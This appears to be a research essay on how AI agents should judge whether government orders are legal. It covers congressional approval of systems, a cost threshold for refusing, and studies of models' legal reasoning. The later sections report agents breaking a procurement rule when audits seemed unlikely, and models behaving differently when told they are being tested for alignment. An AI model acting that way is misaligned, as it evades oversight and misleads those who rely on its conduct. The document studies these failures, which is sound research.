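O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that obeying the law is not enough. Every body of law has gaps, clever agents will be good at finding them, and using a loophole is legal by definition. He therefore wants Congress to approve the most dangerous government systems one by one:

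1. Congress lists the functions in which AI could do most damage to the constitutional order. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States.
2. A statute bans AI from those functions by default, with exceptions for testing and for some narrow systems.
3. The President sends Congress a detailed plan that describes the system, its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and for what.
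4. Congress negotiates changes and passes an ordinary law that approves that system.

Officials who willfully broke the ban and companies that willfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress could look beyond specific rules to how the system behaves in general, much as senators consider a nominee's character for high office.

Congress may be too divided to do this, and its inaction could keep useful technology out of government. O'Keefe calls this concern reasonable but thinks automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. He also proposes a research office for Congress with separate majority and minority staffs, so that members of each party would have experts they trust.

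Under the plan, the President would need a majority in each chamber before using the system at all. Without it, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop the President. However, Congress would first have to enact the ban, and a President could veto it.

Neither test order falls within the functions O'Keefe suggests, since one concerns a construction site and the other a war abroad. Approving a system also would not settle whether a particular order to it was lawful. But Congress could use the approval to settle disputed questions in advance. For instance, it could require a military planning system to treat a blockade as hostilities. A President who wanted the system would have to sign that definition into law.

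### How much doubt should make an agent refuse?

Several of these rules can leave the agent with only a probability that an order is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues do not think an agent should refuse every order that might be illegal, partly because it is often hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts. An agent that is unsure can use a simple formula from decision theory to decide whether to follow the order.

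Let *p* be the probability that the order is illegal, *C_r* the cost of wrongly refusing a lawful order, and *C_h* the cost of wrongly helping with an illegal one. Refusing is a mistake only if the order is lawful, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_r*. Helping is a mistake only if the order is illegal, so its expected cost is *p* × *C_h*. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *C_r* / (*C_r* + *C_h*)

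Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the blockade is illegal, and the Navy asks it to choose which ships to stop. Wrongly helping could get sailors killed and restart the war, so *C_h* is 8. Wrongly refusing would do less harm, because officers can choose the ships themselves, so *C_r* is 2. The threshold is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. The agent's estimate is above that, so it refuses.

The Navy then asks the agent to order food for the crews of the blockading ships. Here *C_r* is 9, because sailors might go hungry, and *C_h* is 1. The threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, so the agent helps, although its view of the law has not changed.

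One could object that the formula makes illegality just another factor to weigh. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan find it troubling to think of government employees treating the law as a set of incentives. But *C_h* should measure the harm an illegal act does to other people and to the rule of law, not the penalty the principal might face. The threshold is also below 100% whenever *C_h* is greater than zero, so an agent that is certain an order is illegal refuses it, whatever the consequences.

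A more serious weakness is that the principal can manipulate the numbers. A commander who tells the agent that a refusal would lead to a thousand deaths raises *C_r* and can push the threshold close to 100%. Designers could fix the costs for each type of task in advance. They could also cap the threshold, for example at 50% for orders to use force, so that the agent never helps with force it considers more likely illegal than not. With a cap, the agent would sometimes refuse in a real emergency.

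The agent can also help partially, by doing the reversible part of a task and leaving the rest to a human. In the blockade, it could track ships and list the choices without recommending which to stop.

### The blockade and the ballroom compared

In the last row of the table, the agent is assumed to think the blockade is 60% likely to be illegal and the ballroom 80% likely.

| Rule | Plan the blockade | Schedule the ballroom crews |
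|---|---|---|
| Own reading | Depends on the method of interpretation | Refuse, if it reads the statutes as most of the judges did |
| Executive's official opinion | Help | Help |
| Soldier's rule | Help | Help |
| Agreement among interpreters | Depends on who counts, since no judge has ruled | Refuse, if the interpreters are the eight judges |
| Signed human opinion | Help once a lawyer signs | Help once a lawyer signs |
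| Company rules | Unclear | Unclear |
| Approval from Congress | Not among the suggested functions | Not among the suggested functions |
| Cost threshold | Refuse to choose ships, but order food | Refuse, unless wrongly refusing is at least four times as costly as wrongly helping |

The official opinion, the soldier's rule and the signed opinion lead to the same answers here, and usually will when a President's act is disputed but defensible. A reasonable argument is enough under all three, and executive lawyers can nearly always find one. An agent that follows any of these rules will rarely stop an act that courts have declined to review.

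The other rules are more likely to make an agent refuse to help with the ballroom than with the blockade, because judges have written about the merits of the ballroom case. Oddly, the agent would then be refusing work that the Supreme Court had just allowed to continue. Refusing would not defy the Court, which did not order anyone to build, but officials would probably accuse the agent of defying it.

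### One model, one reading of the law

A single widely used model could apply the same reading of the law across the whole government. O'Keefe points out that one bad official can do only limited damage, while one AI system might eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies. If that system misread the War Powers Resolution, every military command that used it would make the same mistake at the same time. A trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the others.

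Uniformity can be useful. In New's case, the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces let judges decide whether orders are lawful partly because different military juries might disagree about the same order. OLC exists partly to give agencies a single answer, and the Supreme Court does the same for lower courts. But people know who made those decisions, and a later Attorney General or Court can overrule them. A model's view of the law may come from its training without anyone choosing it, and agencies may discover it only when an agent refuses.

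Developers could make this less dangerous by publishing how their models answer the main disputed questions, so that lawyers can challenge the answers before a model uses them to judge an order. They could also design agents to defer immediately to a new statute or a ruling on the merits.

Using models from several companies would spread the risk of error, but officials could then shop around for a model that accepts an order the others refuse. The Pentagon can also put pressure on a company that keeps its own restrictions, as it did in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Officials would gain least from shopping around under the soldier's rule, because models that disagree about the meaning of "hostilities" would probably still agree that an order to shoot prisoners is illegal.

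## How well do AI models reason about contested law?

Even an AI agent that refuses only plainly illegal orders has to be able to recognize them. An agent that weighs how likely an order is to be illegal needs much better legal judgment. Researchers have tested models' legal reasoning many times, but mostly on questions with an agreed answer. They know much less about how models handle questions on which good lawyers disagree, such as whether a naval blockade counts as "hostilities".

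### Examinations and citation rules

Models have improved quickly at law exams. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned at best a B at law school in 2022, while the company's later o3 model earned several A+ grades, according to a 2026 workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues. GPT-5 scores almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks.

The workshop report also lists questions to ask about any such test: whether its tasks resemble real work, whether experts would agree on the answers, and whether the answers could have leaked into the models' training data. Experts are especially unlikely to agree about contested law. A high exam grade shows that a professor found the reasoning good, but it doesn't show that the conclusion was correct.

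Models that do well on exams can still fail to apply detailed rules exactly. Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, tested six recent models on the Bluebook, a manual of more than 500 pages on formatting American legal citations. They gave each model complete and accurate details of a source and asked for the citation. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 22.7% exactly right and Claude Opus 5, the best of the six, got 51.3%. Giving the models the rules raised accuracy to only 63.1%. Accuracy reached 85.5% when a model picked out the parts of the citation and an ordinary program formatted them.

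Dahl and Martínez see the Bluebook as a useful proxy for following legal rules in general, because its rules are public and detailed and answers are easy to check. But they counted a citation as wrong if a single word was in the wrong typeface, and a model that makes such mistakes might still understand the War Powers Resolution well.

### Models and judges on the same cases

The law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran have given models cases that judges had already decided in experiments. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026) used the appeal of a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Thirty-one federal judges had decided the appeal in an earlier experiment, which varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant.

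GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, largely followed the earlier decision, and the defendant's attitude made no significant difference. The judges responded largely to the defendant's attitude instead, with no significant effect from the earlier decision. When the earlier decision supported convicting a remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while most of the judges overturned it.

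Posner and Saran then asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so it missed the effect that the defendant's attitude had on real judges. An agent that judges legality by predicting courts could make the same mistake. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in explaining their decisions, so a model that learns from judicial opinions is unlikely to detect its influence. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner calls what models learn the "official story" of law.

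The follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), included newer models and used an invented lawsuit over a car accident that left a passenger badly hurt. Her losses for harms such as pain and disfigurement came to $750,000. Kansas law, as the experiment presented it, capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law set no limit. The only question was which state's law applied. In some versions the case was in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived.

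| Who decided | Share of decisions that matched the intended answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% by getting every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. It may have applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the rule was.

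The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so the results don't show that GPT-5 is twice as good at law as a federal judge. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota cases had only one correct answer, because the standard lets judges weigh several connections to each state. The judges chose Nebraska law, which gave the passenger her full damages, more often than the intended answers called for. Some may have misread the facts, while others may have used the freedom of a vague standard to reach a result they thought fair.

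The law in most disputes about presidential power is closer to South Dakota's standard than to Wyoming's rule. When a standard leaves room for disagreement, a model that gives the same answer every time may be treating an open question as settled. Posner said in the lecture that in close cases he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Changing the wording or the order

Older models were often inconsistent on hard questions. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of legal disputes. According to Posner and Saran, the models often gave different answers to the same question, even on the setting meant to remove randomness. Some did so on up to half the questions.

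GPT-5 answered much more consistently in the car accident case. Its answers stayed the same when Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment and should consider sympathy for the parties.

The accident was a fairly easy case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, chosen to be hard because appeal judges had disagreed on them. Some models wrote arguments for each side and others acted as judges. The researchers also varied which side's argument came first. The order has no bearing on who is right, so if a model changes its decision when the order changes, at least one of its two decisions is unreliable, though nobody can say which.

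Suttle and Lillis found that models' apparent openness to persuasion depends on whether they hear two competing advocates or only one. Inside a government, an agent may hear only from the official who wants the operation to go ahead, so results from a simulated courtroom may not apply there.

An agent should also notice when it lacks enough legal authority to support an answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested this and found a trade-off in Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a law firm or court to run on its own computers. Before further training, the model declined to answer in 58.1% of the cases it should have answered. Training on correct answers cut that rate to 7.2% but raised the model's rate of wrong picks from 21.8% to 38.1%. Training an agent to be more decisive may therefore also make it more willing to guess, which would be a serious fault on war powers, where there are few rulings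 to rely on.

### Agents under pressure to break a rule

An AI agent can understand the law and still break it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that most evaluations test how well models perform legal tasks, but few test whether agents obey the law while doing other work.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports a test of the second kind. Twelve models each played a company's purchasing assistant and were told to keep costs down. The company needed printer toner, and a state regulation required it to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

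When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When Okamoto and colleagues added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. Demands from managers to save money also caused many violations. Over the whole experiment, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures may overstate lawbreaking, because some versions of the prompt described the rule as not mandatory.

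Like Holmes's "bad man," the models that broke the purchasing rule compared the cost of breaking it with the savings once they knew that cost. An act that no court will review is an extreme case of weak enforcement. An agent that ignores a purchasing rule because an audit is unlikely might also ignore the 60-day limit on wars once it learns that judges have dismissed every suit to enforce it. The experiment did not test that, and ten of the twelve models were ones that companies can download and run themselves, not the strongest available.

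In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agents mentioned the rule they were breaking in their stated reasoning, so a supervisor who read it could have caught most of the violations.

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that AI agents tend to put completing a task ahead of complying with American copyright law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents break European Union law when users make ordinary requests, and concluded that current training methods do not make agents reliably follow the law.

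*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that agents might obey the law only while they believe someone is monitoring them. Telling models that they are being tested can change their answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models became less willing. Chupilkin concludes that answers given under such a label are poor evidence of what models do without it, but does not conclude that the models were being deceptive.

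### Presidential power

No published study seems to have asked models to judge whether disputed uses of presidential power are legal. Chupilkin's scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost, but never whether the leader had legal authority to start the war.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would have voted in 1,749 Supreme Court cases decided between 2006 and 2026, then placed the models on the same ideological scale as the justices. Some small, older models scored as more liberal than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, while several newer ones, such as GPT 5.4 Mini, were near the center. The scale shows which justices' votes a model's answers resemble, but it doesn't measure whether those answers are legally correct.

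The study closest to the subject is about whether presidential acts did good, not whether they were lawful. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five versions of commercial chatbots to score 40 acts of the last four administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. The chatbots were asked twice a day in September and October 2026. The averages were +2.65 for President Obama's acts, +2.04 for President Biden's, −0.67 for those of the first Trump administration and −2.95 for those of the second. All five chatbots ranked the administrations in that order. When two chatbots scored the same act on the same day, one called it beneficial and the other harmful only about 4% of the time.

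Vasilyev did not try to explain the ranking. The chatbots might have agreed because they had the same evidence or the same bias. A model's judgment of whether an act is good should not affect its judgment of whether the act is legal, since a President's act can be beneficial but illegal, or harmful but legal. Nobody has tested whether models make the two judgments independently.

Vasilyev also found that the chatbots' judgments shifted three times during the month because the companies had made changes with little or no sign on the screen. An agency that relied on a commercial model could get a different answer to the same legal question a week later without knowing why.

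### Borrowing an answer key

The correct answer to a legal question usually comes from a court, so examiners have nothing to grade a model's answer against when no court will review the act. Even court rulings are an imperfect standard. Posner and Saran used invented cases partly because in real ones it is often unclear what the correct result was and whether the judge reached it.

Part of the task has clear answers, and an examiner can test it by asking a model what a dismissal decided. For example, the Supreme Court took no position on whether the 2021 immigration guidelines were legal, so it is wrong to answer that the Court upheld them. An agent that often makes this mistake should not judge unreviewable acts.

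An examiner could test how well a model judges legality itself by using disputes that looked unreviewable until a court decided them. Lower courts dismissed the Jerusalem passport case as a political question, but the Supreme Court later ruled on the merits. The examiner would show the model only what lawyers knew before the ruling and compare its answer with the court's.

There are few such cases, and the model may remember how they ended. In *Commit or Abstain?*, the strongest models could often pick out what a court had held from the citation alone, although hiding the names and citations lowered scores by at most 5.7 percentage points. Hiding the names would not help much with a famous case, such as the one about a boy born in Jerusalem, because the model could recognize the facts. Posner and Saran tested whether GPT-5 had memorized a Kansas decision by giving it the opening, and it could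 not continue the text. But a model that cannot recite a decision may still know who won. Rulings issued after the model's training ended, such as the October 2026 decision on the National Guard in Los Angeles, are safer to use, but courts produce only a handful of these each year.

Another source is merits rulings that a higher court set aside for lack of standing. Trial judges ruled on the merits in the cases about the immigration guidelines, the line-item veto and the members of Congress who held reserve commissions. The line-item veto case is encouraging because the Supreme Court later agreed with the trial judge that the act was unconstitutional.

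But all three of those trial judges ruled against the government, probably because the government has the most reason to press a standing objection on appeal when it has lost on the merits. If nine out of ten such rulings found the act unlawful, a model that always answered "unlawful" would score 90% without reading the facts. The examiner could correct for this by adding cases that the government won, but would still be grading the model against one judge's opinion, which no longer binds anyone.

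An examiner could also look for agreement among experts who usually disagree. Lawyers who had served Presidents of both parties and longtime critics of presidential power would judge the same acts separately, and the test would include only acts that nearly all of them judged the same way. This would leave out most of the acts that matter. In 2011, for example, four senior lawyers in the same administration split evenly over whether the bombing of Libya still involved hostilities.

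Disagreement among experts is still useful for testing a model's confidence. If experts split evenly on whether an act is legal, a model that gives a 99% chance that it is illegal is overconfident, whichever side is right. Experts can also rate the strength of arguments, as they did for Suttle and Lillis, and the examiner can check whether the model rates the same arguments as strong. But lawyers trained in the same tradition may share the same mistakes.

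### Tests that need no answer key

An examiner who does not know whether an act is legal may still know how a change in the facts should affect a model's estimate. Suppose a model puts the chance that a bombing campaign is illegal at 60%. The examiner then changes one fact at a time:

| Change | Estimated chance of illegality should |
|---|---|
| The President and Congress belong to the other party | Stay the same |
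| The user wants the campaign to continue | Stay the same |
| The only person with standing to sue dies | Stay the same |
| Congress votes to authorize the campaign | Fall |
| Congress passes a resolution opposing it | Rise, or at least not fall |

Changing the President's party in a question tests a model for political bias, but if the party that controls Congress stays the same, the change may also matter legally. Congress's silence is weaker evidence that it accepts the campaign when the President's party controls Congress.

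Changing who has standing is the most direct test of whether a model confuses an act's legality with the chance that someone will challenge it in court. If the model's estimate of the probability that the act is illegal drops when the last possible plaintiff dies, that estimate is at least partly a prediction about lawsuits.

These tests can expose a model that judges legality badly, but a model can pass all of them and still be wrong. When Congress authorizes the campaign, one model might lower its probability that the campaign is illegal from 10% to 5%, and another might lower it from 90% to 20%. Both changes are in the right direction, but the models disagree completely about the original campaign.

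They also work only if the model does not change its behavior when it recognizes a test. Two nearly identical questions about an invented President look much more like an exam than government work. Okamoto and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by placing their purchasing assistant in an ordinary workplace chat. To test reasoning about war powers, researchers could likewise ask an agent to draw up a week's patrol schedule, mention in the background documents that the sixtieth day has passed, and record whether the agent raises the issue.
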